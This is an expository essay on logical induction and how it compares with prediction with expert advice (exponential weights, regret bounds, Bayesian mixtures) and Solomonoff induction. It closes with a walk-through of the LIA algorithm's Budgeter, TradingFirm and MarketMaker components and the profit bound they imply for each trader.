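# Logical induction compared with prediction with expert advice and Solomonoff induction

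## What it means to predict as well as a class of rivals

Logical induction is a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues introduced it in *Logical Induction* (2016). They require that no betting strategy in a very large class be able to exploit the probabilities. Two older theories also judge predictions by comparison with a class of rivals. Prediction with expert advice compares a forecaster with a panel of other forecasters. De Santis, Markowsky and Wegman, Littlestone and Warmuth, and Vovk developed it in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Solomonoff induction compares a predictor with every predictor that a computer could run. Ray Solomonoff proposed it in 1964, and Leonid Levin made it rigorous in 1970 and 1971 (Sterkenburg, *Solomonoff induction*, 2026).

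All three theories fit one task. Every day a learner assigns a probability to a claim that is either true or false. The claim might concern tomorrow's rain, the next bit in a file, or the result of a calculation too long to carry out. A theory can guarantee that the learner will do nearly as well as every rival in some class, whatever the answers turn out to be. It can't guarantee accurate forecasts, because if a fair coin decides the answers, even the best forecaster can do no better than assign 0.5 every time. The theories differ in which rivals they include and in what "nearly as well" means.

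### Loss and regret

Comparing forecasters requires a score. Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. If a forecaster gives a claim probability 0.8 and it proves true, the loss is −ln 0.8, or about 0.22. If it proves false, the loss is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61, because the forecaster gave that outcome probability 0.2. Squared loss is (p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. The same forecast of 0.8 has a squared loss of 0.04 if the claim is true and 0.64 if it is false.

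Squared loss never exceeds 1, while log loss becomes infinite if a forecaster gives probability 0 to something that then happens. *An Empirical Comparison of Algorithms for Aggregating Expert Predictions* (2012) points out that, under both scores, a forecaster minimises expected loss by reporting an honest probability. Under absolute loss, |p − y|, by contrast, a person who believes a claim with probability 0.7 minimises expected loss by announcing 1.

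In prediction with expert advice, an expert is any rule, good or bad, that issues a forecast each round, which the learner may consult before making its own. The learner's regret towards an expert is the learner's total loss minus the expert's. Suppose three claims in a row turn out true, and the expert gave each a probability of 0.9 while the learner gave each 0.7. Under log loss, the learner's total is 1.07 and the expert's is 0.32, so the regret is 0.75.

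According to *Online Learning* (2019), the statistician Leonard Savage worked with the same quantity in 1951 but disliked the word "regret", which he found "charged with emotion". Milnor apparently coined the name that same year, and in 1957 Hannan extended the idea from a single decision to a long sequence of games.

A guarantee of small regret can take two forms. The stronger form caps the regret at a fixed number, however many rounds are played. The weaker form lets the regret grow, but more slowly than the number of rounds. For example, if the regret grows like the square root of the number of rounds, it is about 100 after 10,000 rounds, an average of 0.01 per round, and that average keeps falling. In both forms, the bound is an explicit formula that holds for every possible sequence of outcomes, including one that an opponent chooses to maximize the learner's regret.

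### Dominance

Under log loss, one can also compute regret by multiplying the daily probabilities instead of adding up the daily losses. In the example above, the learner gave the whole string "true, true, true" a probability of 0.7³ = 0.343, and the expert gave it 0.9³ = 0.729. The regret is the logarithm of the ratio 0.729/0.343, which is about 0.75. Sterkenburg derives the general result that, under log loss, the regret towards a rival is the logarithm of the ratio of the rival's probability for the whole string to the learner's.

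This leads to the form that the guarantee takes in Solomonoff induction. A predictor P multiplicatively dominates a predictor Q if there is a constant c > 0 such that

P(x) ≥ c · Q(x) for every finite string x.

Taking logarithms of the inequality shows that P's regret towards Q never exceeds ln(1/c). If c = 1/100, P's total loss can exceed Q's by at most 4.6, however long the string is. Conversely, a constant bound on the regret gives a constant c, so dominance and constant regret are equivalent under log loss. The argument does not work for squared loss, because squared losses do not add up to the logarithm of any probability the forecaster assigned to the string.

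Solomonoff's predictor dominates every member of a class of semimeasures because it is a weighted mixture of all of them. A semimeasure assigns probabilities to strings, but the two one-bit extensions of a string may together have less probability than the string itself. The class contains every semimeasure whose values a program can approximate from below. *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Loef Random Sequences* (2007) credits Solomonoff with the predictor and Levin with the proof that it dominates the class. The drawback is that no program can compute the predictor's forecasts.

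### Facts that are already fixed

Another claim to predict is that the 10^100th decimal digit of π is a 7. Guinness World Records' *Pi-high computing achievement* (2026) puts the record for calculating π at 314 trillion digits, which took a single server nearly 110 days. That is roughly 3 × 10^14 digits, so the 10^100th is far out of reach. Its value still follows from the definition of π. The digit isn't random, and a person who could think for long enough would know it without waiting for any observation.

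The sensible probability seems to be 0.1, but standard probability theory does not allow it. If the claim is true, it follows from "1 + 1 = 2", and a consequence must be at least as probable as whatever it follows from. An ideal Bayesian would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Garrabrant and colleagues call this kind of ignorance logical uncertainty and trace its recognition to I. J. Good in 1950.

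The second difficulty, which matters more for the comparison with the older theories, is that a prediction's loss can't be calculated until the outcome is known. A forecast of rain can be scored the next day, and a learner predicting the bits of a file sees each bit as soon as it has guessed. But it may take a thousand years of computing to settle a mathematical sentence, and some sentences are never settled because the axioms neither prove nor refute them. A running total of losses could therefore go indefinitely without a new entry.

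Logical induction handles this by keeping track of which answers are still possible. It uses a deductive process, which is a computable procedure that reveals theorems over time. By day n, the process has produced a finite set of sentences Dₙ, which contains the previous day's set. In the standard example, Dₙ is the set of all theorems of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) with a proof of at most n characters.

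A world is an assignment of "true" or "false" to every sentence in the language. It is plausible on day n if it follows the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and makes every sentence in Dₙ true. A plausible world therefore never makes both a sentence and its negation true, but it can be badly wrong about arithmetic. Early on, there is a plausible world in which our digit of π is both a 7 and a 3, because the rules for "and", "or" and "not" do not connect those two sentences. Such a world stops being plausible when the deductive process outputs a theorem that it makes false.

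### Prices, traders and the criterion

Every day the learner computes a number between 0 and 1 for each sentence φ. In the definition, this number is the price of a share in φ, though it can also be read as a probability. The share is worth 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false, and the learner must buy and sell shares at the prices it sets.

A trader is a strategy for dealing with the learner on these terms. For each day it has a rule that takes the prices up to and including that day's and returns an order, so many shares of this sentence and so many of that one, with negative numbers standing for sales. If the order is for ξ₁ shares of φ₁ at price p₁, and so on up to φₖ, the trader's gain from the day's business is

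ξ₁(φ₁ − p₁) + … + ξₖ(φₖ − pₖ),

with each φ counting as 1 or 0 according to its truth. The quantities ξ may depend on the prices, but only continuously.

Traders' strategies must be continuous in the prices because of sentences such as "the price of this sentence today is below 0.5". A trader that bought this sentence at any price below 0.5 and sold it at any other price would profit whatever the learner did, because the sentence is true and underpriced below 0.5, and false and overpriced from 0.5 upwards. A continuous strategy that buys at low prices and sells at high ones must do neither at some price in between, and the learner can set that price.

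The rivals in logical induction are the efficiently computable (e.c.) traders. A trader is e.c. if some program outputs its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n.

What remains is to say when a trader has beaten the learner. Since many shares never pay out, Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings in every world that is still plausible. Add up all the trades to day n, compute what the total is worth in each world plausible on that day, and collect these values over all days:

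{ value in W of all trades up to day n : n = 1, 2, 3, …, and W plausible on day n }.

The trader exploits the prices if this set is bounded below but not bounded above. A sequence of prices meets the logical induction criterion, relative to a given deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. Any computable sequence of prices that meets the criterion is a logical inductor. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, states the same condition in terms of bounded risk and unbounded profit.

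Suppose the learner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.5 forever, and a trader buys one share a day. Until the theorem appears in the deductive process, the shares are worthless in some plausible world, where the trader has lost 0.5 for each day so far. Afterwards the shares are worth 1 in every plausible world, and the trader gains 0.5 a day without end. The trader exploits the prices because its losses are bounded and its gains are not. The definition requires the bound on losses, so a strategy that buys 10 shares and sells them at a profit, then does the same with 100, then with 1,000, may earn without limit and still not count as exploitation, because the sum at risk also grows without limit.

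The logical induction criterion derives from the "Dutch book" arguments of Ramsey and de Finetti, which hold that a person's probabilities are irrational if a bookmaker can combine bets the person would accept into a certain loss for that person. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes the criterion as a weakening of this standard. The original standard is too strict for anyone who has to reason to learn logical facts because, as the philosopher Ellery Eells observed, a bookmaker can exploit them by knowing just one logical fact that they don't.

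### A trader with no opinion

Suppose that φ and its negation each have a price of 0.3. A trader who buys one share of each pays 0.6. In every plausible world exactly one of the two is true, so the pair is worth 1 and the trader gains 0.4. This holds from the first day, before the deductive process has output anything, and even if the axioms can never decide φ.

"Buy one of each whenever the two prices add up to less than 1" is not a legal strategy, because the order jumps from one share to none as the sum reaches 1. The trader can instead buy 1 − s shares of each sentence, where s is the sum of the two prices, so it sells when s is above 1. At prices of 0.3 and 0.3, it buys 0.4 of a share of each, paying 0.24 for holdings worth 0.4, a profit of 0.16. In general, the day's profit is (1 − s)², which is never negative, and the rule is short enough for any program to write down quickly.

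If this trader cannot exploit the prices, the sum of those squares must stay finite. So s tends to 1, which means the learner's probabilities for φ and "not φ" add up to 1 in the limit.

The trader gets this result without any view on φ, so it could not serve as an expert in the older sense, which requires issuing a forecast. Garrabrant and colleagues regard this as one of the main differences between their framework and earlier ways of pooling advice. A trader looks at the combined prices and bets on a flaw in them, which may lie in how two sentences relate rather than in either one alone. A trader can also profit without a view on either sentence when the axioms prove that at least one of φ and ψ is true but never prove which. Ten shares of φ at 0.2 and ten of ψ at 0.3 cost 5 in total, and once "φ or ψ" is among the revealed theorems, they are worth at least 10 in every plausible world,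 even though neither sentence ever settles.

### Finite, but how large?

The drawback of this generality is that the criterion gives no specific limit on the number of bad days, as the trader in φ and "not φ" shows. That trader gains at least 0.16 on every day the pair costs 0.6 or less. If its total profit could never exceed 8, there could be at most 50 such days. But the criterion doesn't specify a maximum profit, so it implies only that the number of such days is finite, whether 50 or 10^100.

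Regret bounds and dominance constrain a learner's early predictions, but the logical induction criterion does not. An expert's prior weight, its share of the learner's initial trust, fixes in advance how far a suitable learner can fall behind it under log loss. If a learner gave a probability of 0.01 to a claim that came true on each of the first thousand days, while some expert gave 0.99, the learner's regret would be nearly 4,600, which would break any reasonable bound. A logical inductor could assign equally bad probabilities for the first thousand days, or the first billion, and still be a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing the probabilities on finitely many days never changes whether the criterion holds.

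Moving from scored forecasts to bets on unsettled sentences allowed a much wider class of rivals but gave up numerical bounds. That loss may not have been necessary, because many different price sequences meet the logical induction criterion, and a particular one may satisfy something stronger. Garrabrant and colleagues published a specific algorithm, LIA, and the proof that it works gives an explicit upper bound on each trader's profit. That bound does not determine when a given price will be close to its limit, and for the theorems of a theory such as Peano arithmetic, no computable function can give those times, whichever logical inductor one chooses. How much of the older theories' precision can be recovered depends on the rivals, on when their bets settle, and on whether a trader's profit can be used in place of a forecaster's regret.

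## Exponential weights and a fixed panel of experts

Prediction with expert advice is easiest when one expert is perfect. Suppose that 16 experts call every claim true or false, and the learner knows that one of them will never be wrong but doesn't know which. The learner can go with the majority of the remaining experts and drop any expert that makes a mistake. Whenever the learner is wrong, at least half of the remaining experts are wrong too and are dropped, so the learner can make at most four mistakes. With N experts, the limit is log₂ N.

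A rule that drops each expert after its first mistake will eventually drop all of them if none is perfect. *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2006), the standard book on the subject, uses this example to introduce a milder penalty. The learner gives each expert a weight and cuts it by a fixed proportion each time the expert is wrong, so an expert that makes a few early mistakes can still influence later predictions.

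### The algorithm

The exponentially weighted forecaster, also known as exponential weights or Hedge, extends this idea to experts that give probabilities. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) credits it to Vovk in 1990 and to Littlestone and Warmuth in 1994. The learner chooses a loss function and a positive number η, called the learning rate, and gives each of the N experts a weight of 1. Every round then has four steps:

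1. Each expert announces a forecast.
2. The learner announces the weighted average of those forecasts.
3. The outcome becomes known, which fixes everyone's loss for the round.
4. The learner multiplies each expert's weight by exp(−η × that expert's loss).

For example, a learner uses squared loss and η = 1 with two experts, each with an initial weight of 1. One expert gives a claim probability 0.9 and the other gives it 0.2, so the learner predicts 0.55. The claim turns out to be true, so the losses are 0.01 and 0.64, and the weights become 0.99 and 0.53. If both experts repeat their forecasts in the next round, the learner predicts 0.66.

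An expert's weight is exp(−ηL), where L is its total loss so far. With a large η, the learner moves quickly towards whichever expert is ahead and may follow one that was merely lucky, while a small η keeps it close to the plain average for longer.

### The regret bound

The proof tracks W, the sum of all the weights, which starts at N. W falls as the learner's losses add up, but a single good expert keeps it from falling very far.

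W can never be smaller than any one expert's weight. So after T rounds, for every expert i with total loss Lᵢ,

ln W ≥ −ηLᵢ.

In the other direction, each round multiplies W by the weighted average of exp(−η × loss) over the experts. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality in probability theory, applies to any random quantity X between 0 and 1:

ln E[exp(−ηX)] ≤ −η E[X] + η²/8.

Let X be the loss of an expert drawn at random, with chances proportional to the weights. Then in each round ln W changes by at most −η times the experts' average loss, plus η²/8. The proof also needs the loss to be convex, which means that the loss of an average forecast is never greater than the average of the losses. Squared loss and absolute loss both have this property. The learner announces the average forecast, so its own loss can replace the experts' average loss in the inequality. Adding up T rounds, with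 L for the learner's total loss, gives

ln W ≤ ln N − ηL + η²T/8.

The two inequalities for ln W together give a limit on the regret towards every expert:

L − Lᵢ ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The first term on the right comes from starting without knowing which expert is good, and it shrinks as η grows, while the second comes from reacting to chance and grows with η. The two terms are equal when η = √(8 ln N / T), and the regret is then at most √(T ln N / 2). This bound holds no matter how the outcomes are generated.

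With 16 experts and 1,000 rounds, η is about 0.15 and the regret is at most 37, or 0.037 per round. With 100,000 rounds, the regret is at most 372, or 0.0037 per round. This limit grows slowly as experts are added. For 1,000 rounds, it rises from 37 with 16 experts to 83 with a million.

A learner that doesn't know T in advance can't choose η this way. It can instead divide time into periods, each twice as long as the one before, and restart the algorithm in each period with the right η for its length. This "doubling trick" multiplies the bound by about 3.4, raising it from 37 to 127 in the example. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi get a smaller bound by setting η to √(8 ln N / t) in round t. Their bound is 2√(T ln N / 2) + √(ln N / 8), or about 75 in the example, and it holds for every T with the same algorithm.

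The bound on regret is much lower when some expert is nearly perfect. If the learner knows in advance that the best expert's total loss will be L*, it can choose η so that the regret is at most √(2L* ln N) + ln N. For 16 experts and L* = 10, this bound is about 10, even after a million rounds.

### Why the square root remains

Under absolute loss, no method can avoid worst-case regret that grows like √T. Suppose a fair coin decides whether each of 1,000 claims is true, and each of 16 experts predicts every claim by tossing their own fair coin. Any learner loses 500 on average, because a forecast of p loses p or 1 − p with equal probability. Each expert also loses 500 on average, but their totals have a standard deviation of about 16, and the lowest of the 16 is typically about 28 below the average. So for some panel and sequence of outcomes, the learner's regret is at least about 28. Exponential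 weights guarantees that regret is never more than about 37 for 16 experts and 1,000 claims.

The standard deviation and the lucky expert's lead both grow like √T. Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues proved in *How to Use Expert Advice* (1997) that the best guarantee any algorithm can give approaches √(T ln N / 2) as N and T both grow, so even the constant in the exponential weights bound can't be improved for large panels and long games. They also found the exactly optimal strategy, but it generally takes too much computation to be practical.

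The lower bound depends on a difficult panel, and regret may be smaller for other panels. If one expert always predicts 0 and the other always predicts 1, the best learner's worst-case regret over 100 rounds is between 3.5 and 5, as Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show. The general upper bound for two experts is 5.9. If two experts agree in every round but the last, the learner can copy them until then and predict 0.5 in the last round, so its regret is at most 0.5.

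Mathematicians are still working out the exact worst case for small panels. *On prediction from expert advice with more than five experts* (2026) studies a version of the game that has a fixed chance of stopping after each round. Its result for that version multiplies the exponential weights bound by √π/2, or about 0.89, which improves the constant but leaves the square root unchanged.

### Losses that give constant regret

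In the coin example, bold guessing did not raise the experts' expected loss, because under absolute loss every forecast of a fair coin has an expected loss of 0.5. A panel of bold guessers will therefore include some that are ahead by luck. Under squared loss, a forecast of 0.5 has a loss of 0.25, while a forecast of 0 or 1 has an expected loss of 0.5. Bold guessers then fall behind steadily, and luck is much less likely to put one of them far ahead.

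*Tight Worst-Case Loss Bounds for Predicting with Expert Advice*, by Haussler, Kivinen and Warmuth, proves a theorem about this difference for smooth loss functions. If some coin, fair or biased, has more than one best forecast, then no fixed bound on the regret holds for all T. Under squared loss and log loss, every coin has a unique best forecast, and a suitable algorithm has a regret of at most c ln N at every T. Here c is 1 for log loss and 1/2 for squared loss, and neither value can be improved for large panels.

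The proof for exponential weights doesn't need Hoeffding's lemma, which produced the term ηT/8, when the loss is exp-concave. A loss is exp-concave for a given η if exp(−η × loss) is a concave function of the forecast. In that case, the weighted average of exp(−η × loss) over the experts is at most exp(−η × the learner's loss). So ln W falls by at least η times the learner's loss in every round, and the regret is at most (ln N)/η for any number of rounds.

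Squared loss is exp-concave for η up to 1/2, which gives a bound of 2 ln N, or about 5.5 for 16 experts. Vovk's version of the algorithm replaces the weighted average with a different formula for combining forecasts and reaches the optimal ½ ln N, or about 1.4. *Online Universal Learning from Information-theoretic Perspective* (Wu, Grama and Szpankowski, 2026) still proves both the √T bound and the constant bound by tracking the total weight, and uses them as the starting point for newer work on infinite classes and noisy data.

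### Log loss and Bayes' rule

Log loss is exp-concave for η = 1. With that choice, exp(−loss) is the probability that the expert gave to the actual outcome, so step 4 multiplies each weight by that probability. If the weights are scaled to add up to 1, this is Bayes' rule, where the starting weights act as the experts' prior probabilities and the later weights are their posterior probabilities.

Suppose two experts start with weights of 0.5 each and give a claim probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3. The learner says 0.6, and the claim is true. The new weights are 0.45 and 0.15, or 0.75 and 0.25 after scaling. Before scaling they add up to 0.6, which is the probability that the learner gave to the outcome. The same holds in every round, so the probability that the learner gives to a whole string x of outcomes is the sum of the unscaled weights at the end:

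P(x) = w₁P₁(x) + w₂P₂(x) + …,

where wₖ is the prior weight of expert k and Pₖ(x) is the probability that expert k gives to x.

None of the terms is negative, so P(x) ≥ wₖPₖ(x) for every k. This is multiplicative dominance with c = wₖ, so the learner's regret towards expert k is at most ln(1/wₖ) at every T. For 16 experts with equal weights, the bound is ln 16, or about 2.77. This bound is not directly comparable with the 37 above, which applies to losses between 0 and 1, because log loss is unbounded.

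No algorithm can improve on the ln 16 bound for every panel of 16 experts. Four rounds with binary outcomes have 16 possible outcome strings, and each expert could put probability 1 on a different string. The learner's probabilities for the 16 strings add up to 1, so it gives some string at most 1/16. If that string occurs, the expert who predicted it has zero loss and the learner's loss is at least ln 16.

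The calculation is Bayesian, but the guarantee doesn't depend on any belief about which expert is right. In ordinary Bayesian statistics, the prior expresses how likely each hypothesis is to be the true source of the data. Here the bound holds for each expert on every string, even if all the experts are wrong. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi avoid the word "Bayesian" for this reason. *Online Control via Counterfactual Tracking* (2026), which applies exponential weights to control problems, similarly describes the prior as part of the algorithm, not as a model of the data.

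In a betting interpretation, a gambler divides a starting fortune among the experts in proportion to their prior weights and lets each expert bet its own share. At the end, the gambler has at least wₖ times what expert k would have had starting with the whole fortune, whatever the odds were.

### Infinitely many experts

The argument for P(x) ≥ wₖPₖ(x) doesn't depend on the number of experts, so it also works for an infinite list whose prior weights add up to 1. If expert k has weight 2⁻ᵏ, the regret towards it is at most k ln 2. Weights that fall more slowly give smaller bounds for later experts. For example, the weights 1/(k(k + 1)) also add up to 1 and give a bound of ln(k(k + 1)).

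| Expert | Limit with weight 2⁻ᵏ | Limit with weight 1/(k(k + 1)) |
|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| k = 10 | 6.9 | 4.7 |
| k = 100 | 69 | 9.2 |
| k = 1,000 | 693 | 13.8 |

Every bound in the table holds at every T. But no choice of weights gives one bound for the whole infinite list, because weights that add up to 1 must approach zero along the list.

A continuous range of experts is harder, because each one may have a prior weight of zero. For example, suppose there is one expert for each q between 0 and 1, which gives every claim probability q, and the prior is uniform over q. The learner then forecasts by Laplace's rule, which gives the next claim a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) after s true claims out of n. Its worst-case regret towards the best q over T rounds is exactly ln(T + 1), or 6.9 after 1,000 rounds. The best possible algorithm for 1,000 rounds has a worst-case regret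 of about 3.7, and this minimum also grows with the logarithm of T. Constant regret is therefore a feature of countable lists, in which every expert can have a positive prior weight.

Prior weights also work for convex losses between 0 and 1, where the same proof bounds the regret towards expert k by ln(1/wₖ)/η + ηT/8. With weights of 2⁻ᵏ, 1,000 rounds and η = √(8/T), the bound for expert 10 is about 89. *Computable universal online learning* (2025) uses a different construction, which runs only finitely many experts at a time. It divides time into blocks, and in block k, which lasts 2ᵏ rounds, it runs a randomised form of exponential weights from scratch on the first k experts. Expert 10 joins after 1,022 rounds and expert 20 after about a million. The usual bound on expected regret applies to an expert only from the time it joins, so it doesn't limit how far the learner can fall behind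 that expert before then.

### When the excess loss occurs

All of these bounds limit the total excess loss, but not when it occurs. Suppose two experts with equal weights both predict 0.5 for a million rounds, and then one predicts 0.99 and the other predicts 0.01. The learner has had no regret so far, but it has no basis for preferring either expert, so it predicts 0.5 and loses 0.68 more than the expert that turns out to be right.

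The learner can also do much worse than an expert for a long time if it was ahead of that expert beforehand. Let expert A give every claim a probability of 0.9 and expert B give every claim 0.1, with equal prior weights. The first 100 claims are true and the next 100 are false. After the first 100, the ratio of A's weight to B's is 9¹⁰⁰ to 1. Each false claim divides that ratio by only 9, so the learner gives all 100 false claims probabilities above 0.8. Over that second stretch, its loss is about 219 more than B's. After all 200 rounds, the learner, A and B have the same total loss, 240.8, so the learner's regret towards both experts is zero.

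A learner can guard against this by comparing its results with those of a sequence of experts instead of a single one. In Herbster and Warmuth's fixed-share method, the learner redistributes a small part of the total weight among all the experts after every round, so that no expert's weight becomes too small to recover. According to *Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation* (2026), the regret against the best sequence with at most m changes of expert is then of order √(Tm ln(NT)) for bounded losses and m ln(NT) for losses such as log loss. This reduces the harm from long stretches of bad forecasts, but the regret bound now grows with T even for log loss, and it still doesn't give a date after which the forecasts will be good.

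### What the proofs assume

In step 4, the learner needs to know every expert's loss before the next round begins. If outcomes arrive late, the learner keeps using weights that don't yet reflect them. If the delays grow without limit, the guarantee can fail altogether.

Every expert must also issue a forecast in every round, because the algorithm uses the loss on that forecast to update the expert's weight.

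The experts have to forecast before the learner does, because the learner averages their forecasts. They may use the learner's past forecasts, and may even cooperate with an opponent who chooses the outcomes. But if an expert's forecast depends on the learner's forecast for the same round, step 2 becomes circular.

The √T regret bound requires a convex loss with a known range. If losses can be as large as M instead of 1, the learner divides them by M before updating the weights, and the bound becomes M times larger. The constant regret bounds require exp-concavity or a similar property, but the loss can be unbounded.

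Finally, the learner must be able to run the whole panel. Ortner (2022), in *Adaptive Algorithms for Meta-Induction*, a review for philosophers of induction, contrasts this setting with "bandit" problems, in which the learner gets less feedback. With a finite panel, the learner only has to run N forecasters. With an infinite list, it has to cut the sum off, and the safe cutoff may change over time. With weights of 2⁻ᵏ, the experts after the first 20 contribute less than a millionth to the probability of any string. But the probability of a string of 1,000 coin tosses may be about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and to be sure of approximating it well the learner has to include more than 1,000 experts. This is still possible if every expert is a program that always finishes. But a list of all programs includes some that never produce a forecast, and no general procedure can identify them.

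## The logical induction algorithm and its pool of traders

LIA, the algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues published, gives each trader's program a time limit because some programs never finish. It lists every pair of a program and a polynomial, and each pair defines one trader. To find out what trader k does on day n, LIA runs the program in the k-th pair on the input n for as many steps as the polynomial in that pair allows. If the program has written out a valid strategy by then, the trader follows it that day. Otherwise the trader does nothing.

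The time limit makes every trader on the list efficiently computable. The list also includes every efficiently computable trader, because each one's program is paired somewhere on it with a polynomial that gives it enough time. Many of the other entries are programs that never output a strategy, and these are harmless.

LIA has three parts. Budgeter limits each trader's losses, TradingFirm combines the limited traders into one pooled trader, and MarketMaker finds prices at which the pooled trader can make almost no profit. The pooled trader's orders on day n depend on earlier prices and on the prices for day n, which MarketMaker has not yet set. TradingFirm therefore passes MarketMaker a rule that gives the orders at any possible prices, and MarketMaker uses this rule to set the prices for day n.

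### Budgeter

The logical induction criterion concerns only traders whose losses are bounded, but no program can determine in general whether a trader's losses will stay bounded. Budgeter therefore takes a trader and a whole number b and produces a copy of the trader whose cumulative net loss never exceeds b in any plausible world on any day.

Each day, Budgeter checks the new order against every plausible world. The money the copy has left in a world is b plus the value of the trader's past trades there. If this covers what the order would lose in every plausible world, Budgeter leaves the order unchanged. Otherwise it shrinks the whole order by a single factor, chosen so that the copy just avoids overspending in the worst case. If the original trader's total has ever been −b or lower in a world that was plausible at the time, the copy stops trading permanently.

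Suppose a copy has a budget of 2, and its total so far is −1.5 in some plausible world where φ is false. The trader then orders 4 shares of φ at a price of 0.25. The order would lose 1 in that world, but the copy has only 0.5 left, so Budgeter halves the order to 2 shares. At a price of 0.125, the 4 shares would cost 0.5, and Budgeter would leave the order unchanged. The scaling factor changes continuously with the price, so the copy's strategy remains continuous, as required.

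There are infinitely many plausible worlds, but the trader's total depends only on the sentences it has traded. With 30 such sentences there are at most 2³⁰, or about a billion, combinations of truth values, and Budgeter can check each one against the theorems revealed so far. This can take far longer than polynomial time, which is allowed because the time limit applies to the traders on the list, and LIA itself only has to be computable.

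A small budget can permanently stop a good trader. For example, suppose a trader buys one share of "1 + 1 = 2" a day at 0.5, and the theorem appears on day 10. The copy with a budget of 2 spends everything in four days and never trades again, even though its four shares turn out to be worth 4. The original trader's worst total is −4.5, on day 9, so the copies with budgets of 5 or more follow it exactly.

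The same holds for any trader that exploits the prices. Its losses have some finite limit, and every copy with a budget above that limit makes the same trades as the original. LIA can't compute the limit in advance, so it runs copies with every budget.

### TradingFirm

On day n, the pooled trader's order is the weighted sum

Σₖ Σ_b 2^(−k−b) × (the day's order from the copy of trader k with budget b),

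where k runs from 1 to n and b runs through all the positive whole numbers. Trader k joins on day k. LIA ignores anything the trader would have done earlier, and its budget starts from that day.

The sum over b has infinitely many terms, but LIA can calculate it. It uses the traders' strategies to compute a number C that is larger than any amount the first n traders could have lost so far, whatever the prices. Copies with budgets above C have never had an order reduced, so they all place the same order as the original trader. Their weights add up to 2^(−k−C), so LIA can replace their terms with a single term.

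The weights also limit how much the whole pool can lose. A copy with budget b loses at most b, so after weighting it adds at most b × 2^(−k−b) to the pool's loss. The factors 2⁻ᵏ add up to 1 and the terms b × 2⁻ᵇ add up to 2, so the pool cannot lose more than 2 in any plausible world, however many traders have joined.

### MarketMaker

Suppose the pool trades only one sentence and orders 3 × (0.4 − p) shares at price p. It buys below 0.4, sells above 0.4, and does not trade at 0.4, so MarketMaker can choose 0.4. If the pool instead buys at every price, MarketMaker can choose 1, because a share that costs 1 can never bring a profit.

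When the pool trades on many sentences, its order for each one may depend on the prices of all the others. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that suitable prices still exist by using a rule for adjusting prices. The rule adds to each price the number of shares the pool would buy at the current prices, or subtracts the number it would sell, then raises any negative result to 0 and lowers any result above 1 to 1. This rule is continuous because the traders' strategies are. A list of prices for m sentences is a point in an m-dimensional cube, and by Brouwer's fixed point theorem, any continuous map from such a cube to itself leaves at least one point unchanged.

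If the rule leaves the prices unchanged, the pool either places no order for a given sentence, buys it at a price of 1, or sells it at a price of 0. None of these can make money in any world.

Brouwer's theorem guarantees that such prices exist but doesn't give a way to find them. Applying the adjustment rule repeatedly may not work. In the example with 3 × (0.4 − p), a price of 0 leads to 1 and a price of 1 leads back to 0, so the price alternates between them forever. The right prices can also be irrational. If the pool orders 1 − 2p² shares, the only price that works exactly is 1/√2.

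MarketMaker therefore approximates the exact solution. It tries one list of fractions after another until it finds prices at which the pool's order for day n gains at most 2⁻ⁿ in every world. For the order of 1 − 2p² shares, a price of 0.707 leaves the pool buying about 0.0003 of a share, with a possible gain of less than 0.0001. The limit on day 10 is about 0.001, so this price is acceptable. Some list of fractions near the exact solution always works, so the search ends, though it can be extremely long. The daily limits are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so the pool's total gain after any number of days is less than 1.

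MarketMaker does not use the theorems that the deductive process has produced. It limits the pool's profit in every world, including worlds that those theorems have ruled out. Theorems affect prices only through Budgeter. When φ appears as a theorem, the worlds where φ is false stop being plausible, so traders holding φ can no longer lose what they paid for it and have more to spend. Traders that sold φ have now lost money in every plausible world, and some of their copies have to stop trading. Both changes push the price of φ up.

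Sentences that the pool doesn't trade have a price of 0. On the first day only one trader is in the pool, so nearly every sentence starts at 0, including "1 + 1 = 2" unless that trader trades it. A forecaster scored by log loss would suffer an infinite loss if it gave probability 0 to a sentence that turned out to be true. In LIA, no trader in the pool can profit from these prices, because none of them is betting on those sentences.

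### A limit on each trader's profit

Garrabrant and colleagues use these parts to prove that LIA meets the logical induction criterion. They show that if any e.c. trader could exploit the prices, the pool could too. MarketMaker prevents the pool from exploiting them, so no e.c. trader can. The proof uses numerical inequalities, although its conclusion is not numerical.

Take the copy of trader k with budget b, and let V be its total profit up to day n in some world that is plausible on that day. Two facts limit V. The pool's total is less than 1, and all the other copies together have lost at most 2. So

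1 > 2^(−k−b) × V − 2,

which gives

V < 3 × 2^(k+b).

For k = 3 and b = 2, the limit is 3 × 32 = 96. This wealth bound can be derived from Garrabrant and colleagues' proofs of Lemma 5.1.3, which limits the pool's profit, and Lemma 5.3.3, which limits the other traders' losses, though they do not state it as a theorem.

The wealth bound holds on every day and in every plausible world, so it covers bets that have not settled and may never settle. Even if the open bets turn out in the plausible way most profitable for the trader, the copy's profit is below the limit.

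For a trader whose losses always stay below b, the limit is half as large, because the copies with budgets b, b + 1, b + 2 and so on all make the same trades as the original, and their weights add up to 2 × 2^(−k−b). The original trader's profit from day k onwards is therefore less than 3 × 2^(k+b−1).

This gives a numerical limit on the profit of the trader that trades φ and "not φ" and gains (1 − s)² a day when their prices add up to s. The trader never loses, so b = 1 is enough. If it were third on LIA's list, its profit from day 3 onwards would be less than 24. It gains at least 0.16 on each day that the two prices add up to 0.6 or less, so there could be fewer than 150 such days from day 3 onwards. The criterion alone gives no such number.

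A single trader can trade many pairs at once, because the length of its strategy for day n can grow polynomially in n. For example, it could trade n² such pairs on day n. Its profit is the sum of (1 − s)² over all pairs and days, and the same kind of limit applies to that total.

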